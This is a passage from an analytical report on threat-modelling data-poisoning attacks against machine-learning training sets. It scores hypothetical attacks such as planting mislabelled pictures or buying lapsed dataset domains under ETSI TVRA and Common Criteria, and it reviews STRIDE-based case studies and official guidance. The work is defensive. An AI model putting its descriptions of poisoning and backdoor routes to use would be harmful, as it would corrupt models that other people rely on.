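The password thief needs access for more than a day and has to learn how the marketplace arranges its store, which outsiders don't know. The buyer of a domain can read the list because it is public. The dealer who plants pictures also works from public information, provided the maintainers document which sites they search.

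TVRA therefore ranks the two attacks that need no break-in above the one that does. This ranking is sensible and fits the attacker Carlini and colleagues assume, who has little skill or money and no inside knowledge beyond the published addresses.

However, a small change in scoring would alter the ranking. The stolen password scores 14, the lowest sum in the moderate band. At 13 it would be in the enhanced-basic band, its likelihood would rise to 3, and its risk would be 6, the same as the others. ETSI takes its scoring from the evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022), which allows intermediate values when a factor is close to a boundary. An analyst who thinks the thief needs only slightly more than a day in the store could reasonably choose 2 for opportunity instead of 4, which would make the risks equal.

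The lapsed domain's critical rating is much more robust. Its risk would stay at 6 if its sum rose from 8 to 13 or if the threat level fell from moderate to low. For the stolen password, the same fall in threat level would lower the risk to 2, and a rise to severe would increase it to 6.

### Hash checks and the merged entry

The maintainers now add a hash of each picture to the list. The marketplace checks every download against its hash and discards any that don't match. A new picture on a lapsed domain no longer gets into the training set, so the analyst changes the opportunity to "none", which scores 999. The sum is now 4 + 3 + 0 + 999 + 0 = 1,006, which gives a likelihood of 1. The risk falls from 6 to 2, which is minor.

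The planted picture matches its hash because the maintainers computed the hash from the dealer's picture. None of its five ratings changes, so the sum is still 8 and the risk is still 6.

An analyst might object to the 999 points. The Common Criteria methodology reserves "none" for attacks that some other measure makes impossible, rather than treating it as the next step after "difficult", and excludes it for targets that an attacker can reach over a network. But that exclusion appears in a discussion of a guard patrol that would catch an intruder on the premises, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply to a hash check. Even without the 999 points, the dealer would still have to make a picture of fireworks with the same hash as the old picture of a candle. If this took more than six months (19 points) and multiple experts (8 points), those two factors alone would put the attack in the beyond-high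 band, and the risk would still be 2.

If the analyst has recorded both attacks in one entry, called "information corruption", that entry starts with a sum of 8 and a risk of 6. After the hash check, the analyst changes its opportunity to "none", which lowers the risk to 2. The cost-benefit sheet then shows no critical risks, down from one, even though the dealer can still plant pictures. With separate entries, the number of critical risks would have fallen from two to one.

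This mistake would be easy to make because ETSI's threat tree has a single box for information corruption. The separate entry for poisoning "at source" doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the source itself changes when a domain lapses, so the new picture could belong under either entry. The short form for recording a countermeasure would also be identical for both attacks: manipulation, integrity, hash check. ETSI's 2021 distinction between injecting and modifying data doesn't help much either, since the marketplace receives a bad picture during acquisition in both cases.

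The wording of the requirement can have the same effect. "The marketplace shall train only on pictures that match their hashes" is easy to test, but a planted picture satisfies it. Requiring pictures to show what their captions describe would exclude the planted picture, but would be as impractical to test as requiring correct road-sign labels.

ETSI does tell analysts to elaborate all possible attacks, and the Common Criteria methodology requires a separate score for each attack scenario. A product fails its evaluation if any scenario succeeds with less effort than the product is claimed to withstand. An analyst who followed these instructions closely would not merge the entries. But the form has no field for when the data changed. Adding a column for "before or after the snapshot" would separate the two attacks with almost no extra work.

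Even the risk of 2 for the lapsed domain assumes that the hashes are safe. A dealer who replaces a picture can also replace its hash by stealing the maintainers' password. If that theft is about as hard as stealing the marketplace's password, the combined attack falls in the moderate band and has a risk of 4. The Common Criteria methodology warns about such combinations because one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit. ETSI recommends a digital signature on the hashes, so that the dealer would need the signing key as well as the password.

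### Waiting as part of the attack

The dealer who buys a domain in January is ready by 1 February, but the model is not affected until December. It is unclear whether these ten months count towards the time factor. ETSI includes the time "to successfully mount the attack on the asset", and one could argue that the attack has not succeeded until the marketplace trains on the picture. The Common Criteria methodology instead refers to the time to "sustain effort required to mount the attack". The dealer makes no effort after January, so under this wording the wait probably does not count.

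A worked example in the same methodology supports the opposite conclusion. An attacker guesses a pass number at a terminal that allows only five attempts every five minutes. A successful attack takes about 42 hours on average, and the Common Criteria calculation includes all of that time, even the pauses imposed by the terminal. But the attacker has to keep returning to the terminal, whereas a domain owner has nothing to do until the lease needs renewing.

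If the analyst counts the wait, the other four factors for the lapsed domain still add up to 4, and the result depends entirely on the calendar:

| Time from start to training | Time points | Attack potential | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 month | 4 | 8, basic | 3 | 6, critical |
| up to 2 months | 7 | 11, enhanced-basic | 3 | 6, critical |
| up to 3 months | 10 | 14, moderate | 2 | 4, major |
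| up to 4 months | 13 | 17, moderate | 2 | 4, major |
| up to 5 months | 15 | 19, moderate | 2 | 4, major |
| up to 6 months | 17 | 21, high | 1 | 2, minor |
| longer | 19 | 23, high | 1 | 2, minor |

Over the full eleven months, the time score rises from 4 to 19 and the risk falls from 6 to 2, although the dealer does no more work. The analyst could also count ten months of owning the domain as ten months of access. The opportunity rating would then become "difficult", and the sum would be 32.

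On this reading, the marketplace could improve its score by training less often. That would give an attacker fewer openings, and ETSI regards frequent updates to training data as a particular poisoning risk. But it wouldn't make any one attack harder. A longer gap between the snapshot and the download also leaves more time for domains to lapse, and Carlini and colleagues found that older datasets are easier to poison for this reason.

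Under the Common Criteria methodology, the evaluator should estimate the time for the worst case. This partly solves the problem, but ETSI does not reprint it. In the worst case here, the dealer learns the marketplace's training date and starts work on 1 November. The dealer then has no wait, so the lapsed domain scores 8 again.

This remedy fails for the planted picture, which has to be in place by the January snapshot. Even a perfectly informed dealer who prepares in December must then wait eleven months. With the wait included, the planted picture scores 19 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 23, and its risk falls to 2. An analyst who used the worst case, counted the wait and added hash checks would therefore rate both attacks as minor, even with separate entries, although nothing would have made the picture harder to plant.

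Excluding all waiting would also be a mistake, because some defences work by making the attacker wait. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back new content before a snapshot so that trusted moderators have time to reverse malicious edits. Suppose the maintainers hold each picture for two weeks and drop any that the photo site removes in the meantime. The planted picture must now stay on the site for two weeks, so its opportunity rating rises from "easy" to "moderate". This raises the sum to 11, but the risk stays at 6. If the analyst also counts the two weeks as attack time, the time score becomes 7, the sum rises to 14 and the risk falls to 4.

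A workable convention would be to count waiting time only while somebody is looking for the attack. This would include the two weeks of moderation but exclude the months in which a picture sits unnoticed on a website. The time and opportunity factors could accommodate this distinction, but neither ETSI nor the Common Criteria methodology makes it.

### Whether the override rule repairs the score

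TVRA's override rule, which makes a risk critical if *X* + *Y* + *T* > *Z*, might raise the risk rating of an attack whose only difficulty is a long wait. ETSI doesn't explain how to apply the rule to a training set, so the interpretation below extends it for this example and isn't part of the specification.

Let *X* be the service life of the model, which is 12 months because the marketplace replaces it every December. Let *Y* be the time to collect clean data and retrain, say 2 months, and *T* the time to test the new model until the staff trust it again, say 1 month. *Z* is the time the attack takes, including the wait. For the domain that the dealer starts work on in January, *Z* is 11 months:

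12 + 2 + 1 = 15 > 11

The rule applies, and the risk is critical again. This result doesn't depend much on the chosen figures. If the dealer needs *p* months to prepare and then waits *w* months, *Z* is *p* + *w*. The wait cannot be longer than *X*, because the marketplace trains once every *X* months. The rule therefore applies whenever *Y* + *T* is greater than *p*, that is, whenever the marketplace needs longer to repair the model than the dealer needed to prepare.

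The planted picture also becomes critical if the marketplace uses this year's list, since *Z* is then 12 months. If the maintainers instead stopped updating the list three years ago, *Z* is 37 months, because the dealer prepared for one month and the picture was then in place for 36. The left side is still 15, so the rule does not apply and the risk stays at 2. This case is realistic, because Carlini and colleagues report that the lists behind most web-scale datasets remain unchanged long after publication.

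As with the road-sign labels, the rule also raises the rating of an attack that did not need it. Stealing the password takes at most a month, and 15 is greater than 1, so the stolen password moves from major to critical. All three attacks are then in the same class.

An analyst could avoid the problem with the old list by leaving the wait out of *Z*, but would then have no reason to include it in the time factor. Without the wait, the ordinary points give both attacks a sum of 8 and a risk of 6, so the override rule is unnecessary.

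Another mismatch is that none of the four letters stands for the time it takes to notice a problem. In the encryption case, an organisation knows about the threat and can start replacing its protection years in advance, but the marketplace would start retraining only after somebody noticed that fireworks were appearing among the candles.

### One attack or a hundred

Poisoning usually takes more than one picture. Carlini and colleagues cite attacks that often need to alter just 0.01% of an uncurated dataset, or 100 pictures in a list of a million. Suppose the dealer buys five lapsed domains that together host 100 listed pictures of candles, and replaces all the pictures. An analyst could count this as one attack, as five (one per domain) or as 100 (one per picture).

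If the analyst counts the pictures or domains as separate attacks, TVRA's adjustment for repeated attacks raises the impact from 2 to 3 and the risk from 6 to 9. One reason to count them separately is that a dataset doesn't recover between attacks. But the dealer has one aim, and the pictures produce one effect in one training run. A single picture might have no effect, in which case the impact of 2 already describes the harm from all hundred, and raising it to 3 counts that harm twice.

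The number of pictures can also push the score down, if the analyst treats them as "samples" under the opportunity factor. Under the Common Criteria limits, a hundred or more samples make the opportunity "difficult". ETSI's version of that level covers fewer than a hundred, so a hundred pictures fit none of its levels except possibly "none". For sixty pictures the two documents would give different ratings, "difficult" under ETSI's limits and "moderate" under the others. With "difficult" for the hundred pictures, there are four possible results for the same purchase:

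| How the analyst counts | Attack potential | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack, pictures are not samples | 8 | 3 | 2 | 6, critical |
| Repeated attacks, pictures are not samples | 8 | 3 | 3 | 9, critical |
| One attack, pictures are samples | 17 | 2 | 2 | 4, major |
| Repeated attacks, pictures are samples | 17 | 2 | 3 | 6, critical |

Treating pictures as samples is probably a misreading. In the Common Criteria methodology, samples are copies of a product, such as hardware that an attacker may destroy while experimenting and then struggle to replace. The dealer uses up no such copies. The choice between 6 and 9 is harder to settle from the text.

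Both of these are critical, so for the lapsed domain the choice affects only its rank among the critical risks. The choice matters more for the stolen password. If the thief overwrites a hundred files in one evening and the analyst counts them as repeated attacks, the risk rises from 4 to 6 and becomes critical. An analyst who counted files in the cloud store but not pictures on the web would rate the two attacks equally only because they counted inconsistently.

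One reasonable convention is to treat everything that serves one intended change to the model, in one training run, as a single attack. If using more pictures requires more time or access, the analyst can record that in those factors. The lapsed domain would then stay at 6 for the hundred pictures, because buying five domains is hardly more work than buying one.

### The limits of a desk calculation

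Some of these results depend very little on the invented ratings. Adding a ten-month wait gives 19 points for time regardless of the analyst's estimate of the dealer's preparation time, and a rating of "none" outweighs every other factor. One example is also enough to show that the specification does not settle which risk class is correct, if two permitted readings put the same attack in different classes.

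The ratings have no such support. According to the Common Criteria methodology, the point values "are not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. The basic model also leaves out luck, and the dealer's plan needs a good deal of it, because suitable domains have to lapse at the right time and the marketplace has to keep using the same list. An evaluator may depart from the calculated rating to allow for luck, but the methodology gives no formula for this.

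Arithmetic also can't show whether the dealer would finish the work in a month, whether the model would learn anything from a hundred pictures of fireworks, or how many analysts would merge the two entries. Finding out would require checking which domains are for sale, training models on altered data and watching people carry out an analysis. The Common Criteria methodology lets evaluators estimate in many cases, but acknowledges that sometimes the only proof is to carry out the whole attack and then rate the resources it took.

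## Case studies of threat modelling on machine-learning systems

Threat modelling is the work of describing a system and listing what could go wrong with it. Analysts can only score threats that someone has already identified. Several security engineers have published their findings from threat modelling machine-learning systems. Most used STRIDE, a checklist that Microsoft introduced in 1999. STRIDE does not score likelihood or impact, so its value depends on whether its questions help analysts identify the right threats.

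### Six questions about a diagram

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram showing processes (running programs), data stores (databases or folders), external entities (people or services outside the system), and data flows, drawn as arrows between these elements. The analyst then adds trust boundaries, which separate parts of the system that should be trusted to different degrees. In *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Jaal and Bahsi (2025) place the boundaries according to what an attacker could reach. They treat any element with no link across a boundary as trusted and leave it out of the analysis.

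For everything else, the analyst asks up to six questions:

- Spoofing: could somebody pose as another person or program?
- Tampering: could somebody change the data or the program?
- Repudiation: could somebody do something and then deny it?
- Information disclosure: could somebody read what they shouldn't?
- Denial of service: could somebody make the system unusable?
- Elevation of privilege: could somebody gain powers that they were not given?

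Some questions don't apply to some elements. Jaal and Bahsi use a chart from a 2014 textbook by Adam Shostack, a specialist in threat modelling:

| Element | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| External entity | spoofing, repudiation |
| Data flow | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Process | all six |

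An analyst can go through every element of a small system, but in a large one it is more practical to look only at the flows that cross a boundary.

An analyst could answer every question on the chart and still miss the picture planted by the fireworks dealer. The online marketplace doesn't run the photo site, so an analyst would naturally draw the site as an external entity and ask only about spoofing and repudiation. The lapsed domain counts as spoofing, because the dealer has taken over an address that used to belong to somebody else. The planted picture fits neither category, since the dealer uploads it from an ordinary account and has no need to deny doing so. The analyst would also ask about tampering on the arrow from the photo site to the download program, but nobody alters the picture on its way.

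If the analyst drew the photo site as a data store, tampering would be on the list of threats, but they would still have to count a false caption on a new picture as tampering.

### From failure modes to threats

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older technique from military and aerospace engineering. Its users list the purpose of each part of a product, how the part could fail to serve it, and what would happen if it did fail. For the road-sign labels, they might first note that the label file is useless if enough labels are wrong. The wrong labels could come from a bribed annotator or a tired one, so FMEA also covers honest mistakes, which TVRA does not score.

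*STRIDE-AI* (Mauri and Damiani, 2021) presents a method for identifying security threats from the ways a machine-learning system's assets can fail. The analyst lists the assets, looks up how each kind of asset can fail, decides which security property the failure would violate, and identifies the matching STRIDE threat. The analyst then checks whether known attacks could make that threat real.

They name seven kinds of data asset. Two of these, the requirements and the model's outputs, are not training or test data. The other five are:

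| Data asset | How it fails | STRIDE threats |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | it does not represent the domain or suit the model's purpose | spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
| Labelled data | enough items are missing, false or wrongly labelled | spoofing, tampering |
| Augmented data | the added items are inconsistent with the original set | tampering, denial of service |
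| Validation data | somebody has changed labelled items | tampering, denial of service |
| Held-out test cases | accuracy on them does not match the business goals | tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

Engineers use validation data during training to decide when to stop. According to Mauri and Damiani, altering a single item may be enough to end training too early. They list tampering as a threat to both validation and test data, which avoids a gap in ETSI's matching of problems to life-cycle stages, where only availability issues are listed for testing.

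The row for raw data in their table is harder to defend, because it omits tampering even though it includes attacks that stealthily modify raw data. It also mentions reports of companies that published biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it. The omission may be an oversight, since their case study lists tampering beside all three raw-data assets.

Their definition of integrity is also a problem because it requires that "unauthorized third parties" cannot change or add to the information. A company that publishes biased data owns that data and may change it, so its competitors' training data could be thoroughly misleading without any loss of integrity in this sense. ETSI's word "unauthorised" has the same problem in the case of the volunteer who posts a doctored picture.

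Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures for Lightsource, a European renewable-energy company. Sensors at power stations send readings to a data logger, a small card that digitally signs them. The readings then pass through Lightsource's computers to TOREADOR, which trains the model. TOREADOR is a platform from an EU research project in which Lightsource was a partner. The paper describes the steps that "a security expert" would take but mentions no analyst other than the two authors.

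The full list contains 26 pairs of assets and threats, covering nine assets. Six pairs concern the two streams of training data, and another seven concern raw data. The detailed analysis covers only spoofing and tampering for one asset, a stream of labelled training data.

The case study includes an attack tree for each threat. The tree for tampering has two main branches, in which an attacker either injects items that did not come from Lightsource or changes the labels on genuine items. The loggers' signatures let the analyst delete the first branch but not the second, because Lightsource adds the labels after the loggers have signed the readings. An analyst who had only written "tampering: data is signed" would have missed the threat to the labels.

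However, the signature does not rule out false readings. If somebody heats a temperature sensor at a power station, the logger will sign the false reading. The reading comes from Lightsource and nobody has changed its label, so it fits neither branch of the paper's simplified tree. It passes the signature check, just as the planted picture passes the hash check.

To rank the two threats, Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the number of affected users and discoverability, and takes the average:

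- spoofing: (5 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 7) ÷ 5 = 4.0
- tampering: (7 + 2 + 6 + 2 + 5) ÷ 5 = 4.4

Tampering and spoofing both count as medium risks. Tampering scores higher, but two more points on any one factor would make spoofing equal to it. The authors warn that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective, and they use it only for a quick first assessment.

Mauri and Damiani put the choice of controls outside the scope of their paper and say that no control framework designed for machine learning was available. They suggest that a distributed ledger, a record that many parties hold jointly, could eventually provide one. A ledger could help to establish who changed a label and when, but it would store false labels as securely as correct ones.

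### The effect of how the system is drawn

Jaal and Bahsi criticise previous studies, including Mauri and Damiani's later work, for not explaining how they drew their diagrams. Some of these studies show a machine-learning model as an external entity, although it was part of the system. Shostack's chart doesn't list tampering or information disclosure as threats to external entities, so the analyst is never prompted to ask whether somebody could replace or steal the model. Jaal and Bahsi draw the collection of trained models as a data store instead.

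One case study covers a system for monitoring patients at home. Sensors measure blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen, and a phone sends the readings to a medical institution, which uses them to treat patients and train a model. The system's data-flow diagram has two external entities (patients and medical staff), ten processes, two data stores and 25 data flows. Four processes, one data store and nine data flows belong to the machine-learning part, the only part analysed in detail.

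Three of these nine flows stay inside a trust boundary and are excluded. The chart gives three questions for each of the other six flows, four for the store and six for each of the four processes, or 46 in total. The analysis identified 18 threats. It classes ten as conventional, such as eavesdropping on patient data, and eight as adversarial, meaning specific to machine learning.

For reasons of space, the paper prints only a selection of the threats. Data poisoning appears twice in it:

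- An attacker intercepts the training data on its way to the training program, or poses as its sender, and alters the readings or labels.
- An attacker uses malware or a software flaw to get into the program that cleans and labels the data.

Both attacks require a break-in. In the printed selection, raw data from patients appears only as something an attacker might read. But a patient who wears the heart sensor incorrectly, or puts it on somebody else, also changes what the model learns. Patients are external entities, so the chart does not prompt the analyst to consider tampering by them.

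The choice of system narrowed the results too. Jaal and Bahsi assume that the institution does all the data preparation and training itself, and leave supply-chain threats to later studies of purchased products. They also do not rank the threats or choose countermeasures.

To check the result, the researchers surveyed four experts from their own professional networks. All four agreed that the threats were relevant, but three suggested additions. One wanted more on privilege escalation, human error, rogue employees and physical attacks; another mentioned insiders, and a third backdoors. The researchers replied that these threats are not specific to machine learning, although they conceded that some deserve another look. Their reply makes sense for a backdoor in ordinary software, but a backdoor that a model learns from poisoned data is specific to machine learning.

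*SecMLOps* (2026) describes threat modelling for a pedestrian-detection system. A security engineer led discussions with a solution architect, who mapped the data flows, and a data scientist, who looked for weaknesses specific to machine learning. Their matrix includes tampering with image data at an external entity, which could make the detector inaccurate during both training and use. The engineer then estimated likelihood from known attack patterns. This is reasonable for common attacks, but it could underrate the likelihood of poisoning that nobody has yet detected.

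LINDDUN, the best-known privacy method, is a checklist whose categories include linkability (connecting separate records to the same person) and detectability (finding out that a record exists). Jaal and Bahsi deliberately leave privacy modelling out of their study, but mention earlier work by Holik and colleagues, who compared STRIDE with LINDDUN on electronic health record systems that did not involve machine learning. The two checklists can conflict because in STRIDE, the threat is that people can deny their actions, whereas in LINDDUN it is that they cannot. A permanent log of each annotator's labels would help the road-sign contractor trace poisoning, but a LINDDUN analyst would have to list it as a possible threat to the annotators.

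### A dog classifier trained on search results

Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* (2020) describes a much smaller system, Husky AI, which recognises photographs of huskies. The author, a security practitioner, built it using training pictures from Microsoft's Bing image search. The author then entered the design as a diagram in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which automatically generated 96 possible threats.

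Many of the 96 threats were repetitive. The author chose nine related to machine learning to test as attacks. Only one of these targeted the training pictures, with an intruder changing them on disk. Three were attempts to fool the finished model with chosen inputs, and the others involved the model file, the programming notebook and third-party software libraries.

A longer appendix gives 19 threats with their countermeasures. Five concern the loss or manipulation of pictures used for training or testing:

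| Threat | Countermeasure or decision | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody swaps pictures during download | encrypted connection and a check of the server's identity | mitigated |
| Somebody changes stored pictures | restricted access; a store of hashes is under consideration | partly mitigated |
| Somebody deletes pictures | restricted access; download them again from Bing | partly mitigated |
| Somebody changes the validation or test pictures | restricted access; monitor for unexpected changes | partly mitigated |
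| Users upload wrongly labelled pictures | none, because the model does not learn from uploads | not applicable |

This case study is more concrete than the others, and the author admits where a measure was only an idea. However, the list conspicuously omits a person who puts a misleading picture on a website and waits for the image search to return it. Checking the server's identity confirms that the answer came from Microsoft's service, but not who made the picture.

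The author knew that the pictures came from strangers. Another entry states that "images are untrusted", but it concerns a malformed file that could crash the image-processing program or let an attacker take it over. The proposed remedy, running that program in isolation, would protect the computer but would not stop the model from learning from whatever the picture showed.

The plan to replace deleted pictures has a related weakness. Bing may return different pictures the second time, and the picture at a given address can also change, as Carlini and colleagues showed for published datasets. A proposed exercise would test whether the pictures could be recovered quickly. Stored hashes would reveal any differences, but only if they had been computed before the loss.

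### Comparing a bad source with a bad store

*Security Threat Modeling for AI-Based System Architecture* (Marchal, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) analyses general designs for training and running models rather than a particular system. The 21 researchers came from universities and companies in SPATIAL, an EU research project. They worked from a list of nine vulnerabilities. Four are algorithmic, three belong to the supply chain and two arise from a compromised computing platform.

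The classification could mislead readers looking for threats to a data supply chain, because it puts poisoned datasets under the algorithmic heading. The three supply-chain vulnerabilities it lists are compromised machine-learning libraries, pre-trained models and programs for packaging data.

Marchal and colleagues compare three attackers against a model that trains on one central server. They consider a malicious storage platform a greater threat than a malicious data source, because the platform can see and alter the whole dataset while a source controls only its own contribution. They rate label manipulation through user feedback as a moderate threat, since users can affect only a few labels. An annotation contractor would have far more influence than these users.

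This ordering differs from the one in the marketplace calculation, where the password thief who got into the store had a risk of 4 and the owner of a lapsed domain had a risk of 6. Marchal and colleagues compare how much damage each attacker could do, whereas the marketplace calculation gave all the attacks the same impact and compared only how easy they were. If the marketplace's analyst raised the impact of controlling the whole store to 3, the password theft would have a risk of 2 × 3 = 6, and the two attacks would tie. But the dealer needs only a hundred altered pictures, so control of the other 999,900 may be worth very little. Marchal and colleagues also note that a reputable, properly secured cloud service is probably well protected, which would make an attack on the store less likely.

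Marchal and colleagues compare different designs, which is more informative than a single diagram would be. In federated learning, for example, many users' devices each train a copy of the model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server. Each device's owner therefore both supplies data and takes part in training. They think some of these devices are likely to be malicious, and point out that one device can sometimes replace the shared model with its own version. The server can't inspect or hash the data because it never receives it.

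They recommend no particular countermeasures, because existing ones only reduce the problem and depend heavily on the application. They derive eight new security requirements, two of which directly concern training data. The integrity of this data "must" be guaranteed between the sources and the training platform, and the provenance and integrity of inputs from outside parties "should" be verified. The stronger wording therefore applies to the data's transfer from the sources to the platform, and a picture that was already false at its source can satisfy that requirement.

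An earlier requirement, that models must be resilient against poisoning, covers such a picture. But it comes with no practical test, and neither does a requirement for correct road-sign labels.

### Whether "tampering" covers poisoning

Microsoft published advice on this problem for its own engineers before any of these studies appeared. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) told them to assume that both the training data and its provider are already compromised. They called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because standard detection methods were lacking and many developers relied on unchecked public datasets.

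In one example, a company trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An intruder breaks into the website's database and can then change the training data at will. The provider is honest, the connection may be secure, and the company's own computers are untouched. Checking the provider's reputation would not reveal the problem.

If analysts assume that every data source is compromised, every source would have a high likelihood of attack in TVRA terms, so likelihood would no longer help them decide which to fix first. They would instead concentrate on noticing bad data and recovering from it. Marshall and colleagues therefore ask how the engineers would know that their data was poisoned, whether they could trace a problem to where it entered the dataset, and whether they could return to an earlier version of the model. These questions cover detection, which TVRA's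 override rule leaves out.

Two other questions are who can contribute to the dataset and how the engineers would attack its sources if they wanted to harm a competitor. An analyst at the marketplace who tried to answer these questions would very probably think of the planted picture.

The severity ratings are less convincing. Marshall and colleagues rate targeted poisoning as critical and indiscriminate poisoning as important, a lower rating. A targeted attack that put a few fireworks in the wrong category would therefore rank above an indiscriminate attack that ruined an oil trader's model and bankrupted the firm. TVRA at least requires a separate judgement of the impact in each case.

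In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2020), Shostack welcomed the guidance but was puzzled by its advice to change how one views trust boundaries. In his view, the boundary between a company and its data source was always there, so the advice amounts to making sure the diagram includes it. He also worried that the long list of review questions would encourage teams to leave threat modelling until just before release. He preferred questions in the future tense, such as how the team will know if its data is poisoned.

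Shostack's best-known remark concerns perturbation attacks, in which an attacker slightly changes a finished model's input to make the model give a wrong answer. A companion Microsoft document gave the example of noise that makes a model classify a normal X-ray as abnormal, and stated that the attack requires no special privileges. Shostack replied that the attacker would need permission to put the altered X-ray back into the clinical store, and that altering it is ordinary tampering. Even so, he would not expect analysts using STRIDE to discover perturbation attacks without special training.

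An analyst using STRIDE would normally ask whether somebody could change an X-ray, but that question doesn't cover the possibility that a change too small for a radiologist to notice could reverse a model's diagnosis. The Husky AI case study is also inconsistent about which STRIDE category such perturbations belong to, listing them under spoofing in the main text and under tampering in the appendix.

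Poisoning looks easier to find, because even an analyst with no knowledge of machine learning would identify the threat that an intruder could change the stored training pictures. Most of the poisoning threats in the case studies are of this kind, involving changes to data on a disk, on a network or inside a program.

Shostack's doubt probably applies to poisoning at the source, because "tampering" implies altering something that was once correct, and the volunteer's picture was false from the start. Analysts without special training might also underrate the threats they do find. Someone who expects damage to be proportional to the number of altered files could dismiss a hundred pictures in a million as negligible. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue, about confidentiality, that an analyst who doesn't know that a model can retain information from its training data will not look for attacks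 that extract it. In their view, general methods work well for describing a system and its broad threats, but not for identifying specific weaknesses.

*STRIDE-AI* (2026), a generative AI framework separate from Mauri and Damiani's framework of the same name, extends the definition of tampering to include "statistical contamination of training distributions". The planted picture fits this definition because contamination does not require anyone to break an access rule. The framework's users mark the trust boundaries, apply the revised checklist, draw attack trees and choose countermeasures by risk score. They check the threats by testing the finished model with altered inputs and known jailbreak prompts, but neither test is designed to find contaminated training data.

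Another response is to divide poisoning into many separate threats. *FRAME* (2025), a risk-assessment framework, lists targeted poisoning and backdoors separately. It subdivides each by whether the attacker can see inside the model, has the real training data or only a substitute, and gets feedback during training or afterwards. An analyst with this list is unlikely to forget poisoning altogether. But these distinctions describe the attacker's knowledge, and the fireworks dealer could know the same things whether planting a picture before the snapshot or buying a domain after it, so the two attacks could still end up in one entry.

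### Methods tested by their own authors

Almost all of these analysts were demonstrating a method they had designed or adapted. They had also read about poisoning before they began. Mauri and Damiani's table cites published attacks beside each kind of data, and Jaal and Bahsi consulted existing lists of attacks on machine learning. When poisoning appears in their results, it is impossible to tell whether the method led them to it or they remembered it. Testing this would require giving the same system to analysts with and without the method and comparing the threats each group identifies.

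The number of threats a method finds does not show how well it works. The Microsoft tool's 96, the 26 combinations for the energy company and the 18 for the healthcare system are counts of different things, and splitting one threat into three would raise the total without revealing any new danger. There is also no complete list of real threats to compare the results with. Jaal and Bahsi acknowledge this, which is why they asked experts for their opinions.

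Expert agreement is weak support for a threat list when the researchers who wrote the list chose the experts and showed them the finished version. Experts can more easily confirm that each listed threat is plausible than notice a missing one, so the most informative replies in the healthcare survey were those that suggested further threats.

None of the studies reports whether a countermeasure later stopped an attack, and in most, no countermeasures were chosen. Husky AI comes closest because the plan was to carry out the listed attacks, but even successful tests would not cover attacks missing from the list.

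The threat that the Husky AI case study missed is more informative than the one it identified. Its author knew that users could poison a model with wrongly labelled uploads, recorded the threat, and correctly decided that it did not apply. But the author also collected training pictures from the open web and listed no threat from the people who had posted them. Lack of knowledge about poisoning can't explain this omission. More likely, the analysis followed the system's own components, which did not include the websites behind the search engine.

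## What standards and official guidance cover

A checklist written by other people might have reminded Husky AI's author to consider the strangers whose pictures the image search returned. Standards bodies, security agencies and industry groups have published several documents that could serve as one, but they help an analyst in different ways. TVRA is a step-by-step procedure for getting from assets to countermeasures. A catalogue of threats helps only with finding possible attacks, and a list of controls helps only with choosing countermeasures. The analyst also needs a way to rate likelihood in order to decide which threat to deal with first.

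### ETSI's search for existing rules

In 2021 an ETSI working group looked for laws, policies and standards on the security of data supply chains and found none that dealt specifically with the subject (ETSI, *Data Supply Chain Security*, 2021).

The laws it reviewed, in the EU, the United States, China and several other countries, mostly protected privacy. They regulated data according to its content rather than its later use. A photograph of a stop sign usually contains nothing personal, so privacy laws give a carmaker no reason to protect it against relabelling.

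ETSI also noted that attackers could exploit privacy law. Some laws let people demand the deletion of their personal data, and if enough people did so, a model trained on that data might no longer be valid. If a rival firm persuaded hundreds of drivers in one city to request the removal of every photograph showing their cars, the carmaker could lose most of its examples of that city's signs. TVRA's catalogue includes unauthorised deletion, but these deletions would be lawful, so the entry doesn't fit them, just as "unauthorised insertion" doesn't fit a volunteer's doctored picture.

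The working group expected that standards written specifically for data supply chains would be useful. It thought they should contain general principles and leave out particular technologies, because the technologies change fast and often take expertise to apply. It proposed five principles:

- checking hashes
- retraining or fine-tuning on trusted data
- ordinary good security practice, including narrow access rights
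- logging at every stage
- ordinary supply-chain guidance

When explaining the last one, ETSI said people can understand and assess data "in the same way as any other component of a system".

This is reasonable advice for the copy of a dataset in the marketplace's cloud store, where the analyst can ask who has the password and what a thief could overwrite, just as for a customer database. It works less well for data that outsiders supply. The carmaker can test a few cameras from a batch against the manufacturer's specification and reject the batch if they fail. A million captioned pictures have no equivalent specification, and a sample of a few hundred would probably miss a hundred planted ones. An analyst who treats data like any other component would at least also have to ask whether a picture changed before or after the snapshot. ETSI says in the same document that manipulated data is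 a higher security risk for a machine-learning system than for a traditional one.

In one passage, the working group went well beyond ordinary components and recommended protecting the whole chain by hashing and signing the raw data, the exact preprocessing steps, the training algorithm and its settings, the random seeds, the model's initial and final parameters, and the test results. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate seemingly random choices, commonly including the order of the training samples. With all these records, a checker could repeat the training and see whether it produced the same model.

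Rerunning all of the training can take a lot of time and computing power. A checker may repeat only some of the steps, but ETSI warns that a strong attacker can then get round the protection with high probability. Even a complete rerun would not expose the planted picture of fireworks, because the checker would train on the same picture and get the same model.

ETSI published a successor, TR 104 048, under the same title in January 2025. Cadzow (2025), in workshop slides, listed it among the publications of the committee that took over the working group's programme. ETSI added an opening sentence to the scope about security problems that arise from data supply chains, and otherwise kept the 2021 wording almost unchanged. The document is therefore still a review of existing methods with a gap analysis, and an analyst who wants a procedure has to use TVRA.

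### Advice from security agencies

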